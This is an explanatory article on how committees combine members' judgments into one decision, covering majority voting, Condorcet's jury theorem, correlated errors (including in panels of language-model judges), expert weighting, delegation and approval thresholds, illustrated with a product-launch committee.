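# Decision-making by committee: rules for combining many judgments into one organisational choice

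## What a committee's decision rule does

In decision-making by committee, several people settle a question together on behalf of an organisation. Company boards approve mergers this way, central banks set interest rates and appeal courts decide cases. The members usually disagree to some degree, but the organisation can act on only one answer, so it needs a procedure for turning their views into a single decision. The procedure may be a show of hands, an average of forecasts, or a discussion that runs until nobody objects. The study of such procedures is called social choice theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes as a cluster of models and results about combining individual inputs, such as votes or judgments, into collective outputs.

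For example, a household appliance company might have a five-member product committee, chaired by the head of operations, with the heads of finance, sales, engineering and marketing as the other members. It must decide whether to launch a new air purifier, which pays for itself if the company sells at least 42,000 units in the first year. If the committee approves nothing, the company keeps its present range, which is the status quo. This is an ordinary situation. *Organizational Selection of Innovation* (Böttcher and Klingebiel, 2024) describes executives with different backgrounds who meet periodically to review funding proposals. Many of the proposals are outside the executives' own experience, and there is money for only a fraction of them.

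### From five views to one result

A committee member may bring a judgment or a preference to the meeting. A judgment is a view of what is true or how large some quantity is, and it can be right or wrong. For example, the finance head's sales forecast is a judgment that can be compared with actual sales in a year's time. A preference is a member's ranking of the options by how much they want each one. If the head of marketing would rather launch in spring because she enjoys spring campaigns, sales figures can't prove her wrong.

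A profile is the full list of what each member submitted, and an aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that turns any profile into one collective result. In the notation of *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026), member *i* submits *Jᵢ*, the profile is ⟨*J₁*, …, *Jₙ*⟩, and the rule is a function *F* that gives the collective result *J* = *F*(*J₁*, …, *Jₙ*). A committee has a rule only if the result is settled for every profile the members could submit, including unexpected ones. A chair who listens to everyone and then announces the sense of the meeting is following a rule only if the same submissions would always lead her to the same announcement.

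The same forecasts can lead to different decisions under different rules. Suppose the five members forecast first-year sales as follows: finance 20,000, engineering 35,000, operations 40,000, marketing 45,000 and sales 110,000. The average is 50,000, above the break-even point of 42,000, so a committee that uses the average launches the product. The median, or middle forecast, is 40,000, so a committee that uses the median does not. If members vote yes when their own forecast reaches the break-even point and no otherwise, a majority vote rejects the launch by three to two. If any one member can approve a product, the launch goes ahead.

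Because a committee's decision rule affects what the organisation chooses, statements about what "the company" wants need care. In *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, Csaszar and Eklund (2026) object to the habit in business research of treating a firm as one person with one set of goals, when it is a coalition of people whose goals often conflict. In their simplest example, two members each have a 50% chance of approving a project and decide independently. The organisation approves 25% of the time if both must agree, and 75% if either can approve alone. With five such members, the same arithmetic gives about 3% if all must agree and 97% if any one can approve. An outsider might call the first kind of firm timid and the second reckless, although their members are equally inclined to approve.

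Which rules a committee can use depends on what it asks its members to submit.

| What each member submits | Example in the launch case | Rules that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or a no | Launch, or don't | Majority vote; threshold rule (at least *k* of *n* members must vote yes); weighted vote |
| A number | First-year sales | Average; weighted average; median |
| A grade on an ordered scale | Prospects "poor", "fair" or "good" | Median grade; most frequent grade |
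| A ranking of options | National launch first, regional trial next, no launch last | Most first places; two-way majority votes between options; points for each place in the ranking (the Borda count) |
| Answers to linked questions | Can the factory make it for under €60? Will 42,000 people buy it? | Majority vote on each question, with the launch decision following from the answers; majority vote on the launch alone |

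When *k* = *n*, the threshold rule is the unanimity rule, under which one no vote blocks the proposal. In the last row, the questions about cost and demand are premises, whose answers help to settle the conclusion, which is whether to launch.

The rules differ in how much structure their inputs need. Dietrich and List point out that choosing the most frequent answer works for any kind of input, whereas a median needs values that run from low to high and an average needs a genuine numerical scale. A committee cannot average "poor" and "good", for example. Even with numbers, an average can mislead if the choice of scale is arbitrary. If experts rate the severity of an earthquake on a linear scale and then on a logarithmic one, the two averages will not correspond. Temperature avoids this problem because averaging in Celsius and then converting to Fahrenheit gives the same figure as converting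 first.

Inputs also differ in how much information they contain. A committee can work out its members' yes-or-no votes from their forecasts, but not the reverse. In a simulation by Böttcher and Klingebiel, three equally expert evaluators voted on 100 candidate projects, and on average 31 projects received all three approvals. Because a count of three votes has only four possible values, an organisation with money for ten projects would be drawing lots among 31 of quite different quality.

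### Being right and being fair

A committee's decision rule may be judged good because it tends to produce correct answers or because it gives the members' wishes their due, and these two aims are easy to confuse. *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) separates them with a pair of examples. A parent lets three children vote on whether to go to the cinema or play miniature golf, and values their votes in themselves because the treat ought to reflect what the children want. The organisers of a horse race appoint three stewards to vote on whether one jockey improperly cut off another, and value the votes only as a means of finding out what happened on the track.

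Disagreement over preferences differs from disagreement over judgments. If one child wants golf and another wants the cinema, neither is mistaken and neither has a reason to reconsider. If two stewards disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and each has some reason to reconsider. The law professors Kornhauser and Sager admit that the distinction can look blurred in practice, since a preference may rest on a false belief. Someone who prefers meat to fish because of a mistake about nutrition, for example, may switch on learning the facts. The switch corrects a judgment about nutrition and leaves the underlying wish to eat healthily unchanged.

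Company committees rarely have the purity of the treat or the race, and a single yes-or-no vote is enough to show why. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, analyse a member who faces two possible mistakes. A commission error is approving a proposal that turns out badly. An omission error is rejecting a proposal that would have turned out well. Let *P* be the probability, in the member's view, that the launch would succeed, and let *c* and *o* be what a commission error and an omission error would cost that member personally. If the decision were the member's alone, approval would be the better choice when

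(1 − *P*) × *c* < *P* × *o*, that is, when *P* > *c* / (*c* + *o*).

Here *P* is a judgment, while *c* and *o* express a preference. Suppose the heads of finance and sales both put the chance of success at 60%. The finance head would have to explain any loss to the board, so he minds a failed launch three times as much as missing a successful one and needs at least a 75% chance of success to vote yes. The sales head minds the two equally and needs only 50%. They vote differently even though they agree on the chance of success, and someone who sees only the vote count can't tell whether they disagree about demand or about how much a failure would matter.

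Li and Suen give the example of a boardroom vote on a merger, in which managers fear losing out to a new management team while investors want a bigger business. Despite this conflict, managers and investors will all favour the same decision if the evidence for it is strong enough. Similarly, the finance head and the sales head both say yes at a 90% chance of success. Members with different interests can therefore still gain from pooling what they know.

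Much of the theory simplifies by keeping only one of the two aims. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, assume that members of an organisation share the same objectives and differ only in their judgments, whereas Li and Suen assume self-interested members. Shared objectives seem a good assumption for a panel of engineers checking a bridge, but a poor one for a board discussing its own merger. The two papers also number the errors in opposite ways (approving a bad project is "type I" for Li and Suen and "type II" for Sah and Stiglitz), so "omission" and "commission" are safer terms.

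### How a committee differs from an electorate

Many of social choice theory's examples come from elections, and some of its lessons need adjusting before they apply to organisations. The most obvious difference is size. If each of four colleagues is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, they split two against two in three cases out of eight, and the fifth member's vote decides. A voter in a national election can almost ignore the chance of casting the deciding vote. Committee members also differ in expertise in ways their colleagues know about. Böttcher and Klingebiel give the example of innovation boards at pharmaceutical companies, where specialists in different classes of disease each judge proposals in their own field more accurately.

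Most committees meet repeatedly with the same members, a fact that mattered to the earliest designers of voting rules. *Precursors to Public Choice* (McLean, 2019) contrasts Ramon Llull, a thirteenth-century Catalan who devised open voting for religious communities whose members had to go on living together, with Nicholas of Cusa, who in 1434 proposed secret ballots for German princes who gathered only once to elect an emperor. A committee usually also has a chair, who may break ties and often controls the agenda, meaning which questions the members vote on and in what order.

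An organisation can also choose its rule to suit its purpose, and change it more easily than a country can change its constitution. Some venture capital firms, according to Böttcher and Klingebiel, deliberately let a minority of partners approve an investment, because a few enormous successes earn most of the returns and missing one is the most expensive mistake. Li and Suen define a committee partly by the fact that no member can escape the result of its decision, so all have some stake in its quality even when they want different things. Unlike an election, which has to fill a seat, a committee can often approve nothing and leave the status quo in place. That option is seldom neutral, since a company that keeps postponing the air purifier has in practice decided against it.

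### Anonymity and neutrality

Five members voting yes or no can produce 2⁵ = 32 different combinations of votes. A rule assigns "launch" or "no launch" to each combination, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar count to explain why theorists begin by setting conditions that a reasonable rule should meet.

Anonymity means that the members count equally. If the heads of finance and sales swap ballots, the result stays the same. Only the number of yes votes matters under an anonymous rule, and since that number runs from zero to five, 2⁶ = 64 rules remain. Neutrality means that the options count equally, so if every member reverses their vote, the result reverses too. The result with two yes votes therefore determines the result with three, and the same holds for one and four and for zero and five, which leaves eight rules.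 These include majority voting but also the perverse rule under which the option with fewer votes wins, so the two conditions alone do not guarantee a sensible rule.

Organisations break both conditions, often for good reasons. Giving an expert extra weight violates anonymity. Requiring four yes votes out of five violates neutrality, because two members can keep the status quo but it takes four to change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the presumption of innocence in a jury trial, where one verdict is the default and the other needs stronger support. Whether a breach is a fault depends on the aim. Unequal votes need a special justification when the aim is to respect people's wishes, as with the children's treat. But if a company wants accurate sales forecasts and knows its engineering head forecasts better than the rest, it has a reason to give her more weight.

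A tie can force a committee to violate anonymity or neutrality. If the head of marketing is ill and the other four members split evenly, giving the chair a casting vote violates anonymity, and letting the status quo stand violates neutrality. Drawing lots also violates a strict form of neutrality, according to the book chapter *Majority Decision*, which concludes that violating a condition may sometimes be quite harmless. It reports that European parliaments usually let the status quo win a tie on ordinary motions but draw lots when electing a presiding officer.

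### Origins

The theory of these rules developed with long interruptions. In 1785 the French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet published an essay that contained his jury theorem, about the reliability of majorities on questions of fact, and showed that majority preferences can run in a circle. Later mathematicians largely lost sight of the circles, McLean writes, until Charles Dodgson (better known as Lewis Carroll) rediscovered them in the 1870s, while his Oxford college was electing fellows and arguing about architecture. The Scottish economist Duncan Black recovered this work for modern readers. In *The Theory of Committees and Elections*, first published in 1958, Black (1987) recalls that an early version failed to find a publisher in 1947 and that he did not then know the theory had a history. In 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow began to test all possible rules against a list of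 conditions, which led to his impossibility theorem. His paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* starts from voting and the market as the two main methods of social choice in a capitalist democracy. Work specifically on organisations and courts came later. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) asked how an organisation's structure affects how its members' errors combine, and their 1988 paper extended the question to committees that require *k* approvals out of *n*. Kornhauser and Sager had panels of judges in mind when they distinguished preferences from judgments in 1986. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) added that the problem judges face with linked questions can arise in any group of three or more whose decision breaks into parts.

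## Majority voting and expert weights on a yes-or-no question

Anonymity and neutrality left eight possible rules for a committee of five that votes yes or no. Seven of them fail one more condition, which is that a passing proposal must still pass if a member switches from no to yes. Suppose a rule approved the air purifier on two yes votes. By neutrality, the rule would have to reject it on three, so an extra yes would turn approval into rejection. An acceptable rule must therefore reject on two and approve on three. The same condition then requires it to reject on fewer than two and approve on more than three, which is majority voting.

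The American mathematician Kenneth May proved the general result in 1952. He showed that when members can abstain and a vote can end in a tie, majority voting is the only rule that meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A practice it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Every profile has a result, which may be a tie | The chair declares no result when the vote is close |
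| Anonymity | Members count equally | The finance head has two votes |
| Neutrality | Options count equally | A launch needs four yes votes out of five |
| Positive responsiveness | If an option is winning or tied and one member moves towards it, it wins | The vote is a tie unless one side leads by at least two |

The proof starts with equal numbers of yes and no votes. Reversing every vote leaves the totals unchanged, so anonymity and neutrality together require a tie. If one abstainer then votes yes, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a win for yes, and further yes votes preserve the win. The same steps show that no wins when it has more votes.

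May's theorem is about treating members and options fairly, and it doesn't imply that majorities are usually right. Fair treatment may be all a committee needs when its members want different things. But whether the company will sell 42,000 air purifiers is a question of fact, so the product committee would want to know how often a majority is right.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that one of the two possible answers is correct and that every member has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of judging the question correctly. It also assumes that members' errors are independent given the correct answer, so one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. Finally, it assumes that members vote for the answer they judge correct, although strategic voting can arise even when all members want the right answer.

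If the number of members *n* is odd, the majority is right when at least (*n* + 1)/2 of them are right. The probability of this is

*Pₙ* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *pᵏ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. For three members with a competence of 0.6, the chance that all are right is 0.6³ = 0.216. There are three ways for exactly two to be right, each with probability 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.144, which adds 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. Five such members reach 0.683, nine reach 0.733 and 101 reach about 0.98.

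Extra members help because they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose two people join a committee of three. They can change the result only if the first three split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. They turn a wrong decision into a right one with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × *p*², and a right decision into a wrong one with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*)². The ratio of the first probability to the second is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is greater than 1 whenever *p* is greater than one half. At *p* = 0.6, the newcomers correct 10.4% of decisions and make 6.9% wrong, which raises the committee's accuracy from 0.648 to 0.683.

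In a very large group, the share of correct votes settles close to *p*, so a majority is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that a majority of 100,000 voters, each with a competence of 0.51, would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They take this as a sign that some assumption is wrong, since real electorates are not infallible.

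If members are worse than chance, majority voting makes the committee even less accurate than its members. Five members who are each right 40% of the time reach the right decision only 32% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that being right more often than not overall isn't enough either, because the usual modern version of the theorem requires members to be better than chance whichever answer is true. For example, suppose half of all proposed launches are good, and optimistic executives vote for 90% of the good ones but also 60% of the bad ones. Each executive is right 65% of the time, and so is a majority of five. A huge committee of these executives would approve everything and be right only half the time. Requiring more than a simple majority can correct for this optimism.

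### When the evidence misleads everyone

The independence assumption is harder to defend. Suppose all members of the product committee rely on the same market survey. The survey is sound with probability 0.8, in which case each member has a competence of 0.7, and misleading with probability 0.2, in which case competence falls to 0.3. Given the survey's quality, the members' errors are independent.

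If all members rely on the same survey, which has a 0.8 probability of being sound, their errors are correlated. Each member is right with probability 0.7 when the survey is sound and 0.3 when it is misleading, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 overall. If members judge independently given the survey's quality, a majority of five is right with probability 0.837 when the survey is sound and 0.163 when it is misleading, or 0.8 × 0.837 + 0.2 × 0.163 = 0.70 overall. As the committee grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right when the survey is sound and almost certain to be wrong when it is misleading, so its overall probability of being right approaches 0.8 but can't exceed it.

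| Members | Majority right, if errors were independent at 0.62 | Majority right, with the shared survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 68% | 67% |
| 5 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | 89% | 79% |
| Limit for very large committees | 100% | 80% |

Sharing a survey barely lowers the accuracy of a committee of five, but it removes most of the benefit of having 25 members. Halving the chance of a misleading survey would raise a five-member committee's accuracy from 70% to 77%, about as much as adding ten members would.

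Members' errors can be linked even if the members don't influence each other. If the finance head turns out to be wrong, the probability that the survey was misleading rises from 20% to 37%, and the probability that the engineering head is also wrong rises from 38% to 45%. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a government that asks economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and prevents them from communicating. The advisers still read the same figures on banks' balance sheets and interpret them with the same theories. If the figures or theories are misleading, most of the advisers will be wrong. Even weather that gives them all headaches would link their errors. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other's votes, but their errors will still be linked if they rely on the same sources.

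One way to restore independence is to hold all such common causes fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the truth together with these shared circumstances "the problem", and they argue that errors are independent given the problem. But competence then means the probability of being right about that particular problem, and on some problems most people are more likely to be wrong than right. Holding more circumstances fixed therefore makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that members always beat chance. Dietrich (2008) had already argued that no single notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's premises.

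Adding members can make a majority vote less accurate even when each member is right more than half the time on average. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half of all problems are easy, and each person has a 99% chance of getting them right. The other half are difficult, and that chance is 49%. One person is therefore right 74% of the time overall. A very large group is almost always right about the easy problems and almost always wrong about the difficult ones, so its accuracy falls towards 50%. This example should concern an electorate more than a committee, because 49% is so close to half that a committee of five is still right about 74% of the time. But if each person had only a 30% chance of being right on the difficult problems, a committee of five would do worse than one person, at 58% against 64.5%.

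Dietrich and Spiekermann's repaired theorem therefore replaces constant competence with a tendency to be competent. Competence must be at least as likely to be above one half by any given amount as below it by the same amount. If errors are also independent given the problem, larger groups are more reliable, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that competence is above one half, plus half the probability that it is exactly one half. The shared-survey case meets the condition because a competence of 0.7 is four times as likely as one of 0.3, and its limit is 0.8.

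The theorem holds because a majority's accuracy when each member has a 0.7 chance of being right and its accuracy when each has a 0.3 chance add up to one. A larger committee therefore gains as much accuracy when the survey is sound as it loses when the survey is misleading, but the survey is sound more often. Dietrich and List extend the result from yes-or-no votes to medians of numerical estimates.

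A committee can raise the limit on its accuracy by collecting evidence separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own test on the same patient. This is about as close as a group could come to infallibility through size alone. The product committee could similarly commission surveys from several firms, but they could still all be wrong if every survey used the wrong retail price.

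### Shared errors in panels of language models

Shared errors are hard to measure in human committees because few committees answer thousands of questions with known answers. Language models are routinely tested this way. Developers also use panels of models as judges, for example to vote on which of two answers is better, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes.

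Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models make errors independently, using more than 350 models. One of their datasets contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Better models therefore tend to be less independent, which makes it harder to assemble a panel that is both accurate and independent.

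Later work turns such overlap into an effective number of votes. Let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the members always err together. Correlation multiplies the variance of the panel's average error by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. In this respect, *n* members are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large the panel, this number can't exceed 1/ρ.

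In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies, most released in 2024 and 2025. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the label that most of 100 human readers had chosen. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, against about 94% in a simulation where models with the same individual error rates voted independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they had voted independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

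The best single model scored 71.8%, almost the same as the whole panel, and on two similar datasets the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. This comparison slightly favours the single model, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best one. Some of the sentence pairs are also ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may only be a minority reading. But Kohli found a similar correlation when models chose the better of two responses, where the right answers were less open to dispute. Differences in item difficulty accounted for only about 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%. In a rough comparison based on ten human labels per item, the human labellers together were worth four to six independent votes.

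Newer models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each model chose the better response 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

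Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of votes does not predict how accurate a majority will be. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone scored 93.3% with an effective number of only 1.4. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68%. A weaker member who makes different mistakes can help, but those differences do not make up for a lack of accurate members.

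In the made-up case of the shared survey, the correlation between two members' errors is only about 0.11, much lower than in any of these panels, but it is still enough to keep every committee's accuracy below 80%. A committee would do better to ask how often all its sources could be wrong at once than to rely on an average correlation.

### How much weight an expert should have

Members of a real committee also differ in competence, so adding people can lower its accuracy. Suppose one member has a competence of 0.8 and the company adds two colleagues at 0.6. A majority of the three is right only 74% of the time, less often than the first member alone. Adding two colleagues at 0.6 raises accuracy only if the first member's competence is below about 0.69.

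Weighted voting avoids the choice between excluding the colleagues and counting them equally. To find the best weights, assume that yes and no are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, that both kinds of error are equally costly and that errors are independent. Assume also that member *i* has the same competence *pᵢ* whichever answer is true. If yes is correct, each yes voter is right, with probability *pᵢ*, and each no voter is wrong, with probability 1 − *pᵢ*. If no is correct, these probabilities swap. The odds in favour of yes, given all the votes, are therefore

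(product of *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*) over the yes voters) ÷ (product of *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*) over the no voters).

The committee should choose yes if this ratio is greater than 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the best rule is a weighted majority vote in which each member has the weight

*wᵢ* = log(*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*)).

A member who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other answer. If all members are equally competent, the weights are equal and the rule is simple majority voting. If one answer is more likely from the start, or one kind of error does more harm, the best rule has the same weights but needs a threshold other than half the total weight.

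Suppose the engineering head has a competence of 0.9 and the other four members have 0.6 each. When the engineering head is right, at least two of the others must also be right for a simple majority to be correct, which has a probability of 0.821. When she is wrong, at least three of them must be right, with a probability of 0.475. Simple majority voting is therefore right with probability

0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 0.786.

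The engineering head alone would be right with probability 0.9. Her weight is log 9 ≈ 2.20 (using natural logarithms), while each of the other four has a weight of log 1.5 ≈ 0.405, for a total of 1.62. Even if all four disagree with her, she is more likely to be right, with probability 0.64, so the result of the best weighted vote always matches her vote.

At a competence of 0.8, the engineering head's weight would be 1.39, and four united colleagues would outvote her. The best weighted vote would be right 80.5% of the time, against 80% for the engineering head alone and 75% for a simple majority. Most of the gain over a simple majority comes from not letting three less competent colleagues overrule her. Letting four overrule her adds only half a percentage point.

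These weights can lead to worse decisions when errors are linked. Suppose the heads of sales and marketing each have a competence of 0.7 but base their views on the same dealer survey and always agree. The formula gives each a weight of 0.85, so together they outweigh an engineering head with a competence of 0.8 and a weight of 1.39. The weighted vote would count the survey twice and be right 70% of the time, whereas following the engineering head alone would be right 80% of the time. A simple majority of the three would make the same mistake.

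Kohli found that weighting the nine language models by accuracy raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though the weights came from items with known answers. Weights that also accounted for correlations did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority on another. Hossain and colleagues used a small set of trusted examples to choose between simple majority voting and more specialised methods. The procedure chose simple majority voting on all eight outside datasets.

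### Delegation and the problem of finding the expert

An organisation can let its expert decide alone instead of giving that expert's vote more weight. Csaszar and Eggers (2013), in *Organizational Decision Making*, use a mathematical model to compare decisions by one individual, delegation to experts, majority voting and averaging of opinions. They vary how broad the firm's knowledge is and how its environment changes. Delegation does best when members have different expertise, the firm can reliably pass each decision to the right person, and its knowledge suits the environment. Otherwise, voting or averaging may do better, depending on how broad the firm's knowledge is.

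A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows why these conditions matter. In this example, a firm has three specialists, each with a competence of 0.9 in their own field and 0.6 in the other two, and their errors are independent. If every proposal reaches the right specialist, delegation is right 90% of the time and a majority vote 79%. If the firm assigns proposals at random, delegation is right only 70% of the time. Delegation beats voting only if the firm picks the right specialist more than 64% of the time. If the market changes so that new proposals fall outside everyone's field and all three specialists have a competence of 0.6, delegation is right 60% of the time and voting 65%.

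Unlike voting, averaging takes account of how strongly members lean, so the sales head's high forecast could get the launch approved even though most members opposed it. This improves the decision if the sales head knows something the others don't, but makes it worse if he is merely enthusiastic.

Delegation also discards information, even when everyone knows who the expert is. Suppose the engineering head has a competence of 0.7 and her four colleagues have 0.6. If each member votes, the majority is right 71.7% of the time. If one colleague delegates his vote to her, accuracy rises to 72.0%. If two do so, she controls three of the five votes and accuracy falls to 70%.

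Campbell, Casella and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*, studied this kind of arrangement, in which people can either vote or delegate their vote to someone else. In theory, it can beat simple majority voting when people share the same aim and can identify the experts, but only if they delegate sparingly. Participants delegated often, and their groups did worse than they would have if everyone had voted. In an online task where nobody knew exactly how good anyone's information was, participants also overestimated how much the better-informed members knew. When someone delegates to an overrated expert, the group relies more on weak evidence and loses an independent opinion.

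In the earlier example, the engineering head's competence was given as 0.9, but a real committee has to estimate it. If her competence were actually 0.65, following her would be right 65% of the time, while a simple majority with her four colleagues at 0.6 would be right 70% of the time. Deferring to her is better than a majority vote only if her true competence is above about 0.73.

A short track record is weak evidence of a member's competence. A member with a competence of 0.6 has a 25% chance of judging at least 14 out of 20 past proposals correctly, which would suggest a competence of 0.7 or more. If four members with a competence of 0.6 have independent records of this length, there is a 68% chance that at least one of them does this well. Many companies would need years to collect even 20 results, and they usually never learn whether a rejected product would have sold.

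Job titles and confidence can mislead too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a jury theorem for people whom an observer cannot tell apart, so it makes no difference to the observer who said what. Under a further assumption, larger groups of such people are more reliable, though still not infallible. This reliability is relative to what the observer knows, and some members may in fact be much better than others. A committee that cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to give everyone an equal vote when it has no good evidence about who is better.

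## How many yes votes to require

A committee whose members have equal votes can still change which proposals it approves by changing how many yes votes it requires. Majority voting suits a company if good and bad proposals are about equally common and approving a bad one costs about as much as rejecting a good one. If missing a good product costs far more than launching a bad one, a five-member product committee might do better to require only two yes votes. If a failed launch could bankrupt the company, the committee might require four or five.

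Sah and Stiglitz built the standard model of this choice, in which an organisation is a filter for projects. Each member approves a good project with probability *p₁* and a bad one with a smaller probability *p₂*. Members judge independently and report only yes or no, and the organisation goes ahead if at least *k* of its *n* members say yes. The model holds *p₁* and *p₂* fixed, although real members may vote differently once they know the threshold. A project that each member approves with probability *p* passes with probability

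*h* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *pʲ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from *k* to *n*.

This is the sum from Condorcet's theorem with a threshold of *k* votes instead of a majority. It gives the probability of passing a bad project (a commission error) when *p* = *p₂*, and of passing a good project when *p* = *p₁*. One minus the second probability is the probability of an omission error.

Suppose each of five members approves 70% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. For the last two columns, suppose also that half of all proposals are good.

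| Yes votes required | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Approvals per 100 proposals | Share of approvals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 83.2% | 91 | 55% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 47.2% | 72 | 67% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 50 | 84% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 3.1% | 28 | 94% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 0.2% | 9 | 99% |

Each extra yes vote required prevents some commission errors but causes some omission errors. Under the unanimity rule, the committee rejects five out of six good proposals, even though each member alone would approve most of them. This is easy to overlook because 99% of the products the committee launches succeed, and nobody sees what the rejected products would have sold. A company that judges its committee by the success rate of approved products will therefore favour thresholds that are too high.

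Unanimity is also a weaker safeguard when members share their sources. In the earlier example, members shared a market survey that was misleading one time in five, and each member was right 62% of the time. Five independent members with that accuracy would unanimously approve 0.8% of bad proposals. Five members who share the survey approve 3.6%, because a misleading survey can mislead all of them at once.

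Sah and Stiglitz also consider members who review a project in turn. In what they call a hierarchy, each level passes a project up only if it approves, so the project needs everyone's approval. In a polyarchy, a project that one member rejects goes to another, until someone approves it or everyone has rejected it. A hierarchy approves the same projects as a committee that requires unanimity, and a polyarchy approves the same projects as a committee that requires one vote, but reviewing in turn can stop early. With the error rates in the table, either arrangement takes about 2.1 reviews per proposal on average, compared with five for a full committee of five. The drawback is delay, especially in a hierarchy, where every approved project must go through all five reviews one after another.

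### Finding the best threshold

Lowering the threshold from three votes to two changes the result only for proposals that get exactly two yes votes. In the example, 13.2% of good proposals and 30.9% of bad ones do. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the lower threshold pays when

0.132 × gain > 0.309 × loss,

where the gain is what the company makes from a good project and the loss is what a bad one costs it, both measured against the status quo. The gain must therefore be more than 2.33 times the loss. Going from two votes to one adds 2.8% of good proposals and 36.0% of bad ones, so the gain must be more than 12.7 times the loss.

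More generally, let *a* be the share of proposals that are good, *G* the gain and *L* the loss. A committee should approve a proposal with exactly *k* yes votes if

*a* × *G* × *p₁ᵏ* × (1 − *p₁*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ > (1 − *a*) × *L* × *p₂ᵏ* × (1 − *p₂*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The best threshold is the smallest *k* that meets this condition. For the example's five members, with equal numbers of good and bad proposals, the best threshold depends on the gain and loss as follows.

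| Gain divided by loss | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.014 | Approve nothing |
| 0.014 to 0.079 | Require five votes |
| 0.079 to 0.43 | Require four votes |
| 0.43 to 2.3 | Require three votes |
| 2.3 to 12.7 | Require two votes |
| 12.7 to 69 | Require one vote |
| Above 69 | Approve everything without a vote |

The condition is the same comparison a single member makes when deciding how to vote, except that the evidence is the vote count. If two members vote yes and three vote no, there is a 30% chance that the proposal is good, which is enough if the gain is large.

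For example, suppose a good product earns the company €5 million and a bad one loses €1 million. The company earns an average of €2.19 million per proposal if it requires two yes votes, €2.08 million if it requires one and €2.01 million if it requires three. Launching everything would earn €2.00 million, so requiring a majority of three would add almost nothing. The company needs only a rough estimate of its members' accuracy, because two votes are best for any accuracy between about 63% and 83%, if members are equally accurate on good and bad proposals.

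A company that receives mostly bad proposals needs a higher threshold. If only one proposal in five is good, there are four bad ones for every good one, and the company has to divide its ratio of gain to loss by four before using the table. The ratio of 5 falls to 1.25, and the best threshold becomes three yes votes.

The number of votes to require also depends on members' biases. For the optimistic executives described earlier, who approve 90% of good launches and 60% of bad ones, the formula gives a threshold of four votes out of five if the two kinds of error cost the same. With that threshold, the committee is right 79% of the time, compared with 65% under a simple majority.

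Sah and Stiglitz show that the number of yes votes required should rise as a committee grows, but by less than the number of members added. If members are equally accurate on good and bad projects, it rises by about half a vote per extra member, so the best rule gets closer to a majority. For example, if members are right 70% of the time and the gain from a good project is five times the loss from a bad one, the best threshold is two votes out of five (40%) but ten out of 21 (48%). More accurate members also move the best threshold closer to a majority. If the five members were right 90% of the time, three votes would be best until the gain reached nine times the loss.

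### How a threshold changes an organisation's appetite for risk

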